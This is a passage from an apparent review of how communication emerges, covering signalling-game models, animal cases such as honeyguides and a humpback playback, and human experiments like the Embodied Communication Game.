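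Argiento and colleagues saw such outcomes in simulations but suspected that the players might eventually escape, because this kind of learning is slow to settle. Hu and colleagues proved that players can stay stuck permanently. They showed that, for any number of states and signals, learning has some chance of ending in any code made up of separate groups, each linking one state to one or more signals or one signal to several states. They also proved that the expected success rate rises on average during learning, so players can improve steadily and still end up with a flawed code.

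LaCroix reports simulations by the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett, who ran 1,000 games of a million rounds for each number of states. He counted a game as a failure if its final success rate was below 0.8. The failure rate was 9.6 per cent with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. The players still did better than chance in all of these games.

Researchers have reduced the failure rate by making the players forget some of what they have learned, or by removing balls after a failure. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, rearranged the urns instead. In this version, the waiter has an urn for each gesture, filled with balls for the tables. He draws from the urns in a fixed order and uses the first gesture whose urn yields a ball for the table he is serving. If none does, he makes no gesture. His colleague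 chooses between tables in a similar way. Each success with the collar for table A adds an A ball to the collar urn, which makes the waiter less likely to use the collar for any other table.

Shearer proves that this rule leads to a perfect code with probability 1 whenever there are as many signals as states, however unequal the states' probabilities. One set of simulations had five states, the rarest of which came up in about 1 round in 78. After ten million rounds, 99.1 per cent of runs had more than a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Stalling therefore depends on how the players learn and isn't inevitable in the game.

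However, all these players start with a lot in common: fixed roles, a fixed set of signals and a reward from which both can tell when they have succeeded. The signalling is also one-way, because the receiver's act earns the reward but isn't meant to tell the sender anything. Some versions let each player take either role, which gives both practice at sending and receiving but doesn't add a reply within a round.

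### Evolving a signal from a cue or a response

Blythe and Scott-Phillips object that most models of this kind include part of a communication system from the start, so they show how the system improves. To study how communication begins, they argue, a modeller should specify only what agents can do and then see whether any of those actions become signals or responses.

The 2012 model by Scott-Phillips and colleagues applies evolutionary game theory to this question. It leaves out chance variation in who survives and reproduces, and assumes that individuals mix freely and have access to the same signals and states of the environment. Under these assumptions, a population in which nobody signals or responds is evolutionarily stable, so communication may fail to evolve even if both sides would benefit from it.

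Signals and responses can come to depend on each other in two main ways. In ritualisation, the action comes first and others evolve a response to it because it is informative. Biologists have described many cases in animals. In sensory manipulation, the response comes first and a signal evolves to exploit it, as when a driver fits a flashing amber light because other people already slow down for such lights.

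Scott-Phillips and colleagues found that sensory manipulation requires stricter conditions than ritualisation, which would explain why biologists report it less often. Blythe and Scott-Phillips later explained that the conditions are stricter because an animal that already responds to something need not benefit when another animal sets off that response, so it may have nothing to gain from continuing to respond. In ritualisation, the existing action must already benefit the animal performing it, or it would not have evolved. The 2012 model also allows a third route, in which one party makes it known that it intends to communicate, but this may be limited to humans.

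In 2014, Blythe and Scott-Phillips tested the two main routes with the simulated agents described earlier. The agents live on a grid with food at random places, and those that eat more have more offspring. Each agent inherits four numbers, which set how much it uses its light, how strongly the light depends on food, how much it moves and how much it tends to head towards lights. An agent can see only the lights of agents with the same four numbers. This removes any advantage from deceiving others, so the simulation tests whether communication can start, not whether it would survive cheating.

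When all four numbers started at zero, communication never emerged in 500 runs of 1,000 generations each, even though it would have helped the agents find food. It could emerge if the agents started with either lights that came on at food or a tendency to move towards lights, and it was more likely when they started with the lights.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips found two reasons for the difference. If the tendency to follow lights came first, random mutations could make the lights unreliable before communication was established. Preventing these mutations made communication more likely. When the lights came first, allowing mutations to change the direction of movement made no significant difference.

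The other reason is that movement is useful in itself. An agent that wanders finds more food than one that stays still, but an agent that switches on its light gains nothing until others respond. When Blythe and Scott-Phillips adjusted the agents' starting scores to cancel the advantage of moving, which behaviour came first no longer made a significant difference. So communication in their simulation was more likely to start when the missing half of the system was useful for other reasons.

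*The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* describes a simulation with a similar result. Agents returned to a nest after finding food, and when they returned and how long they stayed happened to carry information about where the food was. Other agents evolved to respond to these cues, which then became signals. The agents could also have evolved to signal by amplitude, but this required a new signal and a new response to evolve together. When nothing restricted their use of timing, amplitude signalling never evolved.

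### Learning without knowing what worked

Urn learners can tell from each round's reward whether they understood each other. People often get no such reward and must find out another way, such as by the speaker pointing at what he meant. But if pointing already works, the new signal only duplicates communication that was already possible. Blythe and Fisch (2025) try to avoid this circularity in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*.

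In one model, members of a large population meet in pairs. Before any signal, each has some expectation of the topic, perhaps because of something nearby or a job they have been doing together. The signaller picks a topic and produces one of the signals it remembers for that topic. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to combine its expectations with its own signalling habits and settles on an interpretation. It then remembers the signal as having that meaning, without ever finding out whether it was right.

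Blythe and Fisch derive a condition for communication to emerge when everyone initially uses every signal equally often for every meaning:

λα < C(1 − V)[A − (1 − V) ÷ (1 + V)]

C is certainty, or how much the likely topics vary from one meeting to the next. It is 0 if every meeting offers the same range of topics and 1 if each meeting has a single obvious topic. A is alignment, which is 1 when both agents always have the same expectations. V measures how much individuals differ in their signalling habits, λ is the rate at which old memories fade, and α is the strength of a permanent tendency to use every signal. The derivation assumes that C is small and that the population is large and well connected.

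One of their simulations uses λ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and C = 0.05, which makes the left-hand side 0.0005. With A at 0.9, if everyone has identical habits, V is 0 and the right-hand side is −0.005, so communication can't get started. If V is 0.2, the right-hand side is about 0.009, well above the left. The 0.2 is only an illustration, because V isn't a setting in the model but results from differences between individuals that develop through chance events in their meetings.

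Differences between agents help one signal become dominant because, when two agents influence each other, the more common signal gains slightly more use than it loses. If one agent uses a signal for a topic 80 per cent of the time and another uses it 60 per cent of the time, each moves towards the other. In Blythe and Fisch's simplest case, with two competing signals and perfect alignment, the rate of change is proportional to ε × p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's current rate of use and ε is its distance from their average, here 0.1. The first agent's use falls by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 units, while the second's rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.024 units. Their average therefore rises, so a signal that was ahead by chance gets further ahead. If both agents had used it 70 per cent of the time, nothing would have changed.

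Blythe and Fisch also studied the same agents with feedback about success. In that version, communication emerges reliably only if the number of meanings is below 1 ÷ λα, which is 2,000 for the values above. This limit doesn't apply without feedback. Above it, almost every early attempt fails, and successes are too rare for communication to develop reliably.

The result depends heavily on alignment, meaning that the agents must often be thinking of the same things before they signal. Blythe and Fisch attribute this to shared intentionality, a capacity for joint attention and purpose that many species may lack. The model also has ready-made signals and assigns the roles of signaller and receiver, so the objection Blythe raised earlier with Scott-Phillips still applies. It explains how signals can acquire shared meanings without a reward for success, but not how anyone came to treat behaviour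 as a signal. Blythe and Fisch suggest that transformers, the kind of neural network behind large language models, might develop a shared classification in a similar way if they tried to predict one another's output.

Shearer reached a similar result on a smaller scale. In his model, two agents see the same scene, take turns speaking and hearing, and use one set of habits for both. They strengthen a habit whenever they use a signal or guess its meaning, without an outside reward. In his simulations, both agents arrived at the same perfect code, though he doesn't prove that they always will.

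### When interests conflict

So far both sides have wanted the receiver to act correctly. Suppose instead that a child wants to be fed whether or not it is hungry, while its parent wants to feed it only if it is. If crying has no downside for the child, it will cry in either case, and the parent will learn nothing from the crying.

Crying can be informative if it takes effort. Suppose being fed is worth 10 units to a hungry child and 4 to one that isn't hungry, and crying takes effort equal to 6 units. Only the hungry child gains by crying, so the parent can safely respond. Any effort between 4 and 10 units would work. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith used a game of this kind, the Sir Philip Sidney game, to study signals between relatives. In economics, the Spence game applies similar reasoning to job applicants who can prove their ability only through a qualification that isn't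 worth the effort for weaker applicants. The waiter's path has the same property, since pretending to head for the wrong table takes him more effort than an honest bend.

Huttegger and colleagues describe an outcome that earlier work had largely ignored, in which a lower cost keeps signals partly honest. If crying costs 2 units, the parent can respond to half the cries. A child that isn't hungry then expects to gain 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0 by crying, so it has no reason to prefer either crying or staying quiet, and it cries some of the time. A hungry child expects to gain 3 units and always cries. The parent gets some information from the cry, but less than from a fully honest one.

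Even a sufficient cost doesn't guarantee honest signalling. Huttegger and colleagues report that the Spence game always has another stable outcome, in which nobody signals and nobody would respond if someone did. Cost can explain why a signal stays honest once others respond to it, but not how the signal and response get started.

Opponents can also reach an understanding through their actions. The economist Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Each side shows through its moves and its restraint which limits it will respect, and watches whether the other does the same. Since neither side can spell out the terms, the limit has to be one that both will recognise. Schelling's examples came from war, where "no gas" is a clearer limit than "some gas", and a river is a clearer boundary than an arbitrary line.

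Suppose two fishing crews share a bay but don't speak to each other. One crew stops at a headland, although there are fish beyond it. If the other crew crosses the headland, the first crosses in the opposite direction the next day and then goes back. By going back, it gives up fish, which makes its offer to stay on its own side more believable, and it shows that its crossing was a reply and not a change of plan. If the second crew then stays on its own side for the same reason, the exchange meets the definition of two-way communication. Schelling's argument helps explain why the crews would settle on the headland, but it helps less if the bay has two equally prominent headlands.

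### Finding out whether anyone is answering

The first crew still has to work out whether the other boats are keeping to their side in reply or because the fish have moved. This is a problem of detecting contingency, and an agent can approach it with the same Bayesian reasoning that an observer uses to infer a goal.

Suppose that a responder reacts to an act with probability 0.8, and that something resembling a reaction happens by chance with probability 0.2 when no responder is there. A reaction is then four times as likely with a responder as without one. Three reactions in three tries multiply the odds that a responder is there by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the odds were even at first, the probability of a responder rises to about 0.98. Two reactions and one failure would raise it only to 0.80, because the failure divides the odds by four. A lamp with a motion sensor could also pass this test,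 so the calculation can show that something is responding but not that it is acting in order to be read.

The calculation also assumes that the agent knows how often chance reactions occur. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Javier Movellan published a model of a learner that has to estimate this rate as it goes along. He wanted to explain how ten-month-old infants find out whether an unfamiliar object is responding to them. The learner times its sounds to gain as much information as possible about whether a responder is present. A responder reacts soon after the learner makes a sound, whereas background noise can occur at any time.

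A simplified example shows why such a learner should act and then wait. Suppose it is considering three explanations for what it hears. "After acting" means the second in which a responder would react, and "while waiting" means any later second before the learner acts again.

| Explanation | Chance of a sound after acting | Chance of a sound while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Responder in a quiet room | 0.8 | 0.2 |
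| Quiet room, no responder | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Noisy room, no responder | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the learner acts three times and hears a sound each time, it can almost rule out an empty quiet room. But a noisy room would have produced the same result as often as a responder would. If the learner started with equal belief in the three explanations, its belief in a responder is now about 0.50. If it then waits for three seconds and hears nothing, the noisy room becomes 64 times less likely relative to the other two explanations, and its belief in a responder rises to about 0.97. A learner that kept making sounds could never make this comparison, because a responder might be reacting during every second.

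If both sides behave this way, they can start taking turns without any rule about whose turn it is. Each makes a sound and then stays quiet long enough to notice whether the other reacts. A reaction during the pause is easy to recognise as an answer. It also serves as the other side's own test, which gives that side a reason to pause in turn. If both make sounds at once, neither can tell whether it has been answered.

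## Field observations of animals

In the models, ritualisation starts with a movement that already benefits the animal making it. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in natural conditions, described such movements long before anyone simulated them. They could not watch a signal evolve over thousands of generations, so they reconstructed its history from the behaviour of living animals. When animals acquire signals within a lifetime, researchers can observe the change directly, or test the animals' reactions by playing sounds to them.

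### From take-off to courtship display

Julian Huxley and Niko Tinbergen were among the ethologists who developed the idea of ritualisation. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, following the ethologist Daanje, describes a clear case, the turkey's courtship display. The display begins with what any bird does before it jumps or takes flight. The bird bends its legs, lowers its breast, raises its hind parts and folds its neck until its head is almost back at its shoulders, with its wings slightly open. Its body is now like a compressed spring, and when it jumps, its legs straighten and its neck stretches forward.

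A male turkey courting a female takes up much of the same posture as a bird taking off. He raises his hind parts a little, folds his neck and draws his head back almost to his raised back feathers. But his legs aren't bent, so he isn't about to jump. He also raises and spreads his tail, partly spreads his wings downwards and holds the pose for a while, whereas a bird taking off holds it only for a moment.

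If this is ritualisation, the crouch was at first a cue that the bird was about to move. Once others reacted to it, selection could exaggerate the tail and wings and drop the bent legs, which are useful only for jumping. The trigger also changed, as the turkey now adopts the posture because a female is nearby, not because he is about to fly. Ethologists call this change of trigger emancipation, which *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution of elaborate courtship displays* describes as the signal separating from its original trigger.

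Signals also tend to become more uniform than the movements they came from. *Studies of the Behavioral Sequences* quotes the zoologist Desmond Morris, who described "a fundamentally variable reaction becoming constant in form". The crouch before a real jump may be deep or shallow, depending on the jump. A display that varied as much would be harder to recognise, but one that never varied could not show how strongly the animal was motivated. Morris called the usual compromise "typical intensity".

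Ethologists infer which behaviour came first by comparing species. Many kinds of birds crouch before take-off to help them jump, but only some have a display that resembles the crouch. It is far more likely that the turkey's ancestors turned a crouch into a display than that many other birds turned a display into a crouch. The display also includes details, such as the drawn-back head, that make sense in a jump but have no obvious use for a bird standing still, which suggests they are left over from the take-off crouch.

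This method reveals more about the ancestral crouch than about the birds that watched it. It doesn't show which birds were watching, what they gained by reacting, or why females became interested in a movement that once indicated a bird was about to leave. The models require answers to all three questions.

### Do apes learn their gestures or inherit them?

Morris noted that a similar change can take place within an individual's life. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues argue that great apes acquire most of their gestures in this way, which they call ontogenetic ritualisation. *Gestural acquisition in great apes* gives the example of a chimpanzee infant that wants to be carried. The infant grabs its mother's leg to climb up, and she lowers her back to help. After this has happened several times, she can tell what the infant wants from the beginning of its action, and she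 starts to lower her back at the first touch. The infant then learns that a touch is enough and stops grabbing.

According to *The origin of great ape gestural forms*, Tomasello's group drew on Tinbergen and on Frans Plooij's observations of chimpanzees. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* recounts how Plooij followed the development of the arm-raise gesture. At first, a mother might lift her infant's arm to groom underneath it. By six and a half months, the infant might raise its arm itself to make room for her. Plooij saw an 11-month-old infant start a grooming session by raising its arm. This order fits the theory, but an inherited gesture that matured at about 11 months could produce the same order.

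Halina, Rossano and Tomasello looked for the process in bonobos by studying how mothers and infants start a carry. They found that pairs differed in the gestures they used, and one infant used a gesture that none of the others did. Such differences are expected under Tomasello's account, because each pair has its own history of interaction.

Richard Byrne, Catherine Hobaiter and others hold that apes inherit most of their gestures. *Great ape gestures*, which argues for this view, cites comparisons in which individual apes' repertoires were as similar between communities as within them. If apes had learned gestures by copying their neighbours, each community should have had something like a local dialect. A few gestures seem more common at some sites, but researchers may have missed rare gestures elsewhere.

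This comparison is strong evidence against copying but weaker evidence against ontogenetic ritualisation, which does not involve copying. Infants everywhere have similar bodies and need to be carried, groomed and fed, so separate pairs could easily develop similar gestures.

Hobaiter and Byrne therefore tested ritualisation more directly by comparing two chimpanzee gestures with the practical actions they look like. One gesture was a begging reach, which resembles taking food, and the other resembles moving a grooming partner into position. They compared features including the direction of the palm, the position of the fingers and which part of the hand came first. These details differed between gesture and action, which they took as evidence that the gestures had not come from the actions. Tomasello and Josep Call objected in *Thirty years of great ape gestures* that Hobaiter and Byrne had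 chosen these pairs because they were alike in basic form.

The objection has some force, because ritualisation is supposed to change a movement. A difference in finger position can refute it only if the theory predicts that finger position should survive. But Tomasello and Call's defence has the same weakness, because if a gesture may keep any part of an action and lose any other, almost any resemblance will support the theory.

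It is also uncertain what share of ape gestures is inherited. According to *Social negotiation and "accents" in Western lowland gorillas' gestural communication*, the studies usually cited to support inheritance reported good evidence of it for only two of 66 gesture types in chimpanzees and eight of 100 in gorillas. The lack of evidence for the others doesn't show that apes learn them.

To tell whether an infant learns a gesture by ritualisation or inherits it, researchers would need to film the same mother–infant pairs from before the gesture appears. If the infant learns it, the mother should first begin reacting to the start of the infant's action, and the infant should then shorten the action over many repetitions. An inherited gesture could appear complete on its first use, even if the mother had never reacted early. The start of a journey is a good time to film because every mother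 and infant must set off together many times. Fröhlich, Wittig and Pika (2016), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, studied these moments in two wild chimpanzee communities. Infants raised by a foster mother would provide another test, particularly if she had responded to them unusually.

Ape gestures are signals wherever their forms came from, and Byrne's side of that dispute accepts that apes control them flexibly. Neither origin makes an exchange two-way, since a mother who grooms an infant when it raises its arm hasn't necessarily signalled back.

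### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

The greater honeyguide, an African bird that eats beeswax, knows where wild bees nest but needs help to reach the wax. People can subdue the bees with smoke and open the nest but have trouble finding it. As Spottiswoode and Wood explain in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), the bird attracts people with a chattering call and then flies from tree to tree towards a nest. Honey-hunters also call to the birds, to find one and to keep it with them. Yao hunters in northern Mozambique give a loud trill and then a grunt, roughly "brrr-hm". The bird knows where the nest is and the hunter knows that he is looking for honey, so each has private information that the other needs.

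Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether each side's behaviour was informative, starting with the bird's. Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate* reports that 73 of 97 hunts led by a bird found at least one nest. The researchers also tracked 58 journeys to nests at least 80 metres away. The average direction of the bird's first 40 metres of travel was only 1.7 degrees off the nest, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016), which reproduces the paper's results. Individual journeys varied more, but the errors to left and right largely cancelled out.

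To test the hunters' call, Spottiswoode and two Yao hunters made 72 searches of 15 minutes each. On each search, a loudspeaker played one of three types of recording every seven seconds, with 24 searches for each type: a hunter giving the "brrr-hm" call, a hunter saying his name or a word such as "honeyguide", or a ring-necked dove. A honeyguide offered to guide them on 16 of the searches with the call, compared with six with words and eight with the dove. They found a nest on 54 per cent of searches with the call and 17 per cent with either of the other sounds.

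The spoken words matter because a bird can also tell from them that people are nearby. As Spottiswoode explained in The Naked Scientists' *A sweet tale of cooperation*, the same hunters recorded the words and the call. If the birds had been responding only to human presence, the two should have worked equally well. Loudness didn't explain the difference either. According to Why Evolution Is True, birds that were already guiding stopped when the recording changed from the call to another sound, which suggests that they keep listening while they guide.

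In 2023, Spottiswoode and Wood tested whether honeyguides had learned the call. The Hadza of northern Tanzania attract the birds with a melodic whistle instead of a trill and grunt. The researchers played recordings of both calls, and of men shouting their own names, on 77 walks in Mozambique and 75 in Tanzania. The Tanzanian walks lasted 30 minutes instead of 15 because the drier landscape had fewer birds and bees. The table gives the percentage of walks on which a honeyguide began to guide.

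| Place | Hadza whistle | Yao trill and grunt | Man's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania (Hadza area) | 81.5 | 24 | 26.1 |
| Mozambique (Yao area) | 25.9 | 73.1 | 50 |

Honeyguides appear to learn the local call, because two other explanations don't fit the evidence. If the birds were born with a liking for both calls, both should have worked well in both places. Nor does each call seem to carry further in its home landscape. Spottiswoode and Wood measured how much each recording faded between 3 and 30 metres from the loudspeaker. The whistles faded least, but each type of sound faded by a similar amount in both countries.

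Honeyguides don't seem to need to learn guiding itself. Young ones try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest, even in regions where people rarely follow them. They can't learn the call from their parents, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other species' nests. They may learn it from the honeyguides that gather to eat leftover wax, but nobody has tested this.

The evidence is stronger in Tanzania than in Mozambique. When Spottiswoode and Wood compared the Yao call with each of the other sounds in Mozambique, its advantage over the whistle was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its advantage over shouted names was not (p = 0.097). They suggest that almost any human voice may be a useful cue in that part of Mozambique, where most people are likely to be interested in honey. In the Tanzanian hills, many voices belong to Datoga herders, who don't hunt for honey. The 2016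 experiment found a clear difference between the call and spoken words in Mozambique, so the two results together still suggest that honeyguides respond to the call itself.

The hunters who detected the guiding birds could hear which recording was playing, so they might have looked and listened harder during the call they trusted. This seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 81.5 versus 24 per cent, but using observers who couldn't hear the loudspeaker would rule it out.

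Once a local call exists, neither side gains by abandoning it. In earlier work, Hadza hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a bird's help and 0.5 without it. Spottiswoode and Wood combined these figures with their own guiding rates. A hunter in the Hadza area who whistles for half an hour to attract a bird can expect

0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8 nests an hour

while one who uses the Yao call can expect about 1.2. A bird that ignored whistles would also lose partners. This is the structure of Lewis's signalling game, and the call is a convention in the same sense.

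The choice of call may not be entirely arbitrary. Hadza men hunt animals while they look for honey, and some told the researchers that they whistle to "sound like birds". Yao honey hunters in the study area don't hunt mammals and worry more about meeting elephants or lions, so an obviously human call might help scare those animals away. Nobody has yet tested how the mammals react.

More recent work has looked for variation within one region. University of Cape Town's *Study shows humans use local dialects to communicate with honeyguides* (2026) describes recordings of 131 hunters from 13 villages in the same Mozambican reserve. Live Science's *In the search for bees, Mozambique honey hunters and birds share a language with distinct, regional dialects* reports that the calls varied with the distance between villages, regardless of habitat, and that hunters who moved to another village adopted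 its dialect. Recordings of people can't show whether the birds notice these smaller differences. To test that, researchers would have to play calls from neighbouring villages to the same birds.

The partnership meets the definition of two-way communication better than any other animal case here. Hunters call because of the effect on birds, and the playbacks show that birds change their behaviour in response. Birds chatter and lead, and hunters change their route to follow. The experiments varied only the human call, so the evidence that people respond to the bird comes from watching hunts. But it is hard to see how hunters could reach so many nests by following a bird without reading its movements.

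A honeyguide can learn which call precedes a meal without forming any view of what the caller believes, so its response to the call does not by itself show mutual awareness. Yao hunters leave wax for the bird, and *To Bees or Not to Bees* reports that they believe an unrewarded honeyguide will later lead people to fewer nests, or to dangerous animals. The study found that honeyguides do sometimes lead people to animals other than bees, but probably not as punishment.

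### Twenty minutes with a humpback whale

*Interactive bioacoustic playback as a tool for detecting and exploring nonhuman intelligence* (McCowan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2023) describes a single encounter with a humpback whale, whereas the honeyguide experiments compared many walks with different sounds. In August 2021, the researchers lowered a loudspeaker into the sea off Alaska and played a recording of a "whup", a call that biologists think humpbacks use to keep in contact. A female called Twain, at least 38 years old, stayed within about 100 metres of the boat. In 20 minutes, the researchers played the recording 38 times and Twain called 36 times. They heard no whups in the 20 minutes before or after.

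McCowan and colleagues played the first three whups at random times. After Twain replied, they timed each playback according to her calls. Later, they measured the silence from the end of one call to the start of the next, and compared the pause before each of her calls with the pause before the preceding playback. For example, a 10-second pause before the playback and a 12-second pause before her next call would make up 45 and 55 per cent of the total. They counted anything between a 50:50 and a 41:59 split as a match.

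Observers on the upper deck, who didn't know when the recording was playing, divided the encounter into three phases based on Twain's breathing and movements. In the first, which the researchers called engagement, her calls came closest together, and her pauses were 9.9 times more likely to match the loudspeaker's than in the second, agitation. In the third, she turned away and left. McCowan and colleagues concluded that the interaction was intentional and that she had coordinated her calls with the playback.

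She was silent before and after, so the loudspeaker probably prompted her calls. It is harder to tell whether she adjusted her timing, because the researchers were adjusting theirs. If she called at a steady rhythm of her own and they played the recording about halfway between her calls, the pauses on either side of it would match without any adjustment by her.

The comparison with ordinary calling is also weak. It used six whups from the day before, when Twain was in a group of nine whales, and nobody could tell which whale had made them. *Caller identification and characterization of individual humpback whale acoustic behaviour* identified the callers and found that humpbacks regularly call back and forth with gaps of 100 seconds or less. Twain may have been calling as she would with any other whale. The recording came from her own group and may even have been of her own voice.

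McCowan and colleagues shuffled their data 1,000 times to test whether one of their timing results could be due to chance. This test can show whether a pattern within these 20 minutes is likely to be accidental, but not whether Twain would repeat it or another whale would produce it. On other days, the team played 15 archived whups and got no response. They suspect whales respond more to callers they know, which is plausible, but they formed that explanation after the one success.

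She may also have found the sound unpleasant. During the second phase she made forceful, wheezy blows, which biologists associate with excitement or agitation. *Bidirectional Interactions With Humpback Whale Singer Using Concrete Sound Elements* describes playing sounds to singing humpbacks off La Réunion in 2018. An observer watched for changes in breathing and for whales moving away, because both can be signs of disturbance.

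A more informative experiment would switch in random order between periods when researchers play the recording in response to the whale and periods when they play it equally often regardless of what the whale does. If many whales called differently in the two kinds of period, the researchers could conclude that the whales were sensitive to being answered.

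## Laboratory experiments with people

Unlike Twain, people can explain afterwards what they were trying to do, and an experimenter can control what each of them sees, hears and knows. Experiments with people can therefore show how they turn an ordinary action into a signal when they have no other way to send one. But adult participants already have a language and are usually told that they have a partner, so their behaviour can't reveal how communication starts among creatures that have never communicated.

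### The Embodied Communication Game

In Scott-Phillips's example of the tilted cup, eye contact helps the waitress recognise a message. He wrote in *The Psychologist* that he designed the Embodied Communication Game to find out whether people can communicate without such help. *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) describes the game and two experiments with it.

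Two players sit at networked computers and never meet. Each controls a stick man in a box of four squares, and each square is red, blue, green or yellow at random. Both players see both stick men move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They can move as much as they like before pressing the space bar to finish. The screen then shows all the colours, and the pair scores a point if both stick men are on the same colour. The colours change every round, but the two boxes always have at least one colour in common.

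To score reliably, the players have to agree on a colour before they finish. Each player sees only the other's stick man moving and the end of the other's turn, and the moves they could use to communicate are the same ones they need to reach the right square. The stick men jump between the centres of squares, so players can't trace letters. A pair's result is its longest unbroken run of points, which makes it hard to do well by playing fast and getting lucky.

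Twelve pairs played for 43 minutes, including three minutes of practice, and completed about 207 rounds on average. Seven pairs said they had managed to communicate, and their longest runs ranged from 14 to 83 points. The other five pairs' longest runs ranged from three to seven points. All the players were fluent in a language, so knowing how to communicate in words was not enough to ensure success in the game.

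Five of the seven successful pairs built their code in a similar way. They began by going to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it. If each square's colour is independent of the others, both boxes contain red in a little under half of the rounds, so this habit helps but soon fails. A player with no red square would do something odd, such as moving back and forth along one side or circling the whole box. Players later explained that they had meant "No red!" A partner who understood would choose another colour despite having red. After some mismatches the pair would settle on, say, blue, and the odd movement came to mean "blue". They then easily agreed on movements for the last two colours.

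Once a pair had a finished code, the players could communicate in both directions. Suppose one player has only red and green squares and the other has only blue and green. The first goes to red and waits. The second has no red, so she makes the movement for green, and the first then goes to a green square and finishes. Scott-Phillips and colleagues counted dialogue from the first time a player who lacked the signalled colour responded by signalling something else. Successful pairs that reached this point earlier tended to have longer best runs (r = −0.75 between the share of rounds played before dialogue and the final score).

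The odd movement worked because the partner expected something else. Circling the box looks strange only to someone who expects you to walk straight to red, just as stopping fifty metres before the bridge does only to someone who expects drivers to stop at its mouth. To test this, Scott-Phillips and colleagues looked for movements that a player repeated without a break in two successive rounds, and treated them as attempts to signal. They found attempts in 17 of the 24 pairs in the two experiments. The partner caught on in all six of the pairs that already shared a default colour, but in only three of the other 11.

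The second experiment helps to rule out the possibility that the pairs that settled on a default colour were simply better at the game. Its 12 pairs played under one extra rule, which they didn't know about: after a pair scored on a colour, that colour would not be available to both players in the next round. A pair could therefore never score twice in a row by always going to red, although any finished code would have worked as well as before. Only two pairs succeeded, compared with seven in the first experiment (p = 0.035). With only 12 pairs per version, the size of the effect is uncertain.

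Scott-Phillips had predicted that communication emerges only where cues or coercion exist first, and he treats this game as an exception because neither is possible in it. Three successful pairs fit his description well: one player invented a whole code, based on the number of moves or oscillations, and kept using it until the other noticed. The remaining six needed a shared habit first. The habit gave the partner an expectation that a signal could then break, and the second experiment suggests that many pairs need such an expectation. The habit isn't itself a cue, because a player with no red might also walk straight to some square. The players also knew that their partner was watching and wanted the same prize, which no animal at the start of ritualisation could know.

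In a later study, *Quantifying the Emergence of Symbolic Communication*, a teacher has to convey a logical rule, rather than just a colour, to a student by moving around a map. The student then applies the rule on new maps.

### Galantucci's game, with a channel supplied

*An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems* (Galantucci, 2005) describes a game in which pairs of players could send each other marks. Each player controlled an agent in a set of four rooms and could see only the room it was in. The agents started in different rooms and had to end up in the same one, but each could change rooms only once. Without communicating, a pair could expect to succeed half the time.

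The players could draw with a stylus on a pad, and both saw the result. But the marks faded quickly, and the pad recorded only sideways motion while the trace drifted steadily down the screen. Letters, numbers and pictures came out unrecognisable, so players had to invent their own signs.

Nine of the ten pairs reached the target score within three hours, taking 76 minutes on average. One of the nine needed repeated prompting from the experimenter because a player thought the game was a matter of luck. Galantucci then tested the other eight pairs with and without the pad. They gained an average of 22.5 points in five minutes with it and lost 16.5 without it, so their success depended on the signs.

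Nine of Galantucci's ten pairs succeeded, compared with seven of 12 in the Embodied Communication Game. This doesn't show that the supplied channel made the difference, because Galantucci's pairs also had much more time. Only three of them reached the target within 43 minutes, the length of an Embodied Communication Game session. The tasks and the standards for success also differed.

The failures are more informative. In the pair that never solved Galantucci's game, both players used signs, but one used the same sign for the room she was in and the room she was going to. Her partner tried several times to establish what each sign meant, and she didn't go along with him. Both could tell that the marks were messages, but they couldn't agree on the meanings. Pairs that failed at the Embodied Communication Game often got stuck a step earlier, when one player didn't recognise the other's repeated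 movement as a signal. People who are given a channel may also not see its use. The player who needed prompting ignored the pad for most of the first hour, saying that "you can't draw or do useful stuff with it".

Galantucci's players also used actions to explain their signs. Some pairs stopped playing and toured the four rooms together, agreeing on a sign for each. Each room had a different icon on the floor, and a player could draw a sign while bumping the agent against the icon to show what the sign referred to. The four pairs that named the rooms this way took 15 to 48 minutes. Four other pairs, which learned by trying signs and watching what happened, took 80 to 135 minutes.

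### The Tacit Communication Game

The Tacit Communication Game has no separate channel either, but its players know in advance who will send and who will receive. De Ruiter, Noordzij and colleagues (2010) used it in *Exploring the cognitive infrastructure of communication* to study how senders design messages for a particular receiver and how receivers work out what senders intend.

The board has three rows of three squares, and each player has a token. According to a University of Groningen guide to a simplified version, both players have the same goal but only the sender knows it. The sender moves first and must bring his own token to its place while using the same moves to show the receiver where hers belongs.

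Suppose the sender starts in the centre and his place is the bottom right corner, while the receiver's is the top left corner. If tokens move along rows and columns, he could reach his place in two moves. Instead he goes to the top left corner, pauses, and then crosses the board to his own corner, which takes six moves. The receiver can use inverse planning to infer why he made the four extra moves. Because he also passed through several other squares, the pause shows her which one he meant. If her place were on his direct route, he would make no detour, and she would have to rely on the pause alone.

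*Integrating stereotypes and factual evidence in interpersonal communication* (2024) used a similar game with more participants. Ninety-five seventeen-year-olds each played 40 rounds in which they had to show a partner which of 13 places on the nine squares held an object. Their avatar could move only to the centre of a square, so in this version a pause alone couldn't identify the place when a square contained more than one. The players found ways to convey the location that their partner understood, and different pairs settled on different ways. The partner was a confederate (someone working for the experimenters), so the study is better evidence about people who send such messages than about people who receive them.

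In the original game, de Ruiter and his co-authors found people "remarkably successful" at communicating without a conventional code, especially when the sender got feedback from the receiver. Feedback lets the sender drop a movement that the receiver has misunderstood. But the signalling may be one-way, as in Lewis's game.

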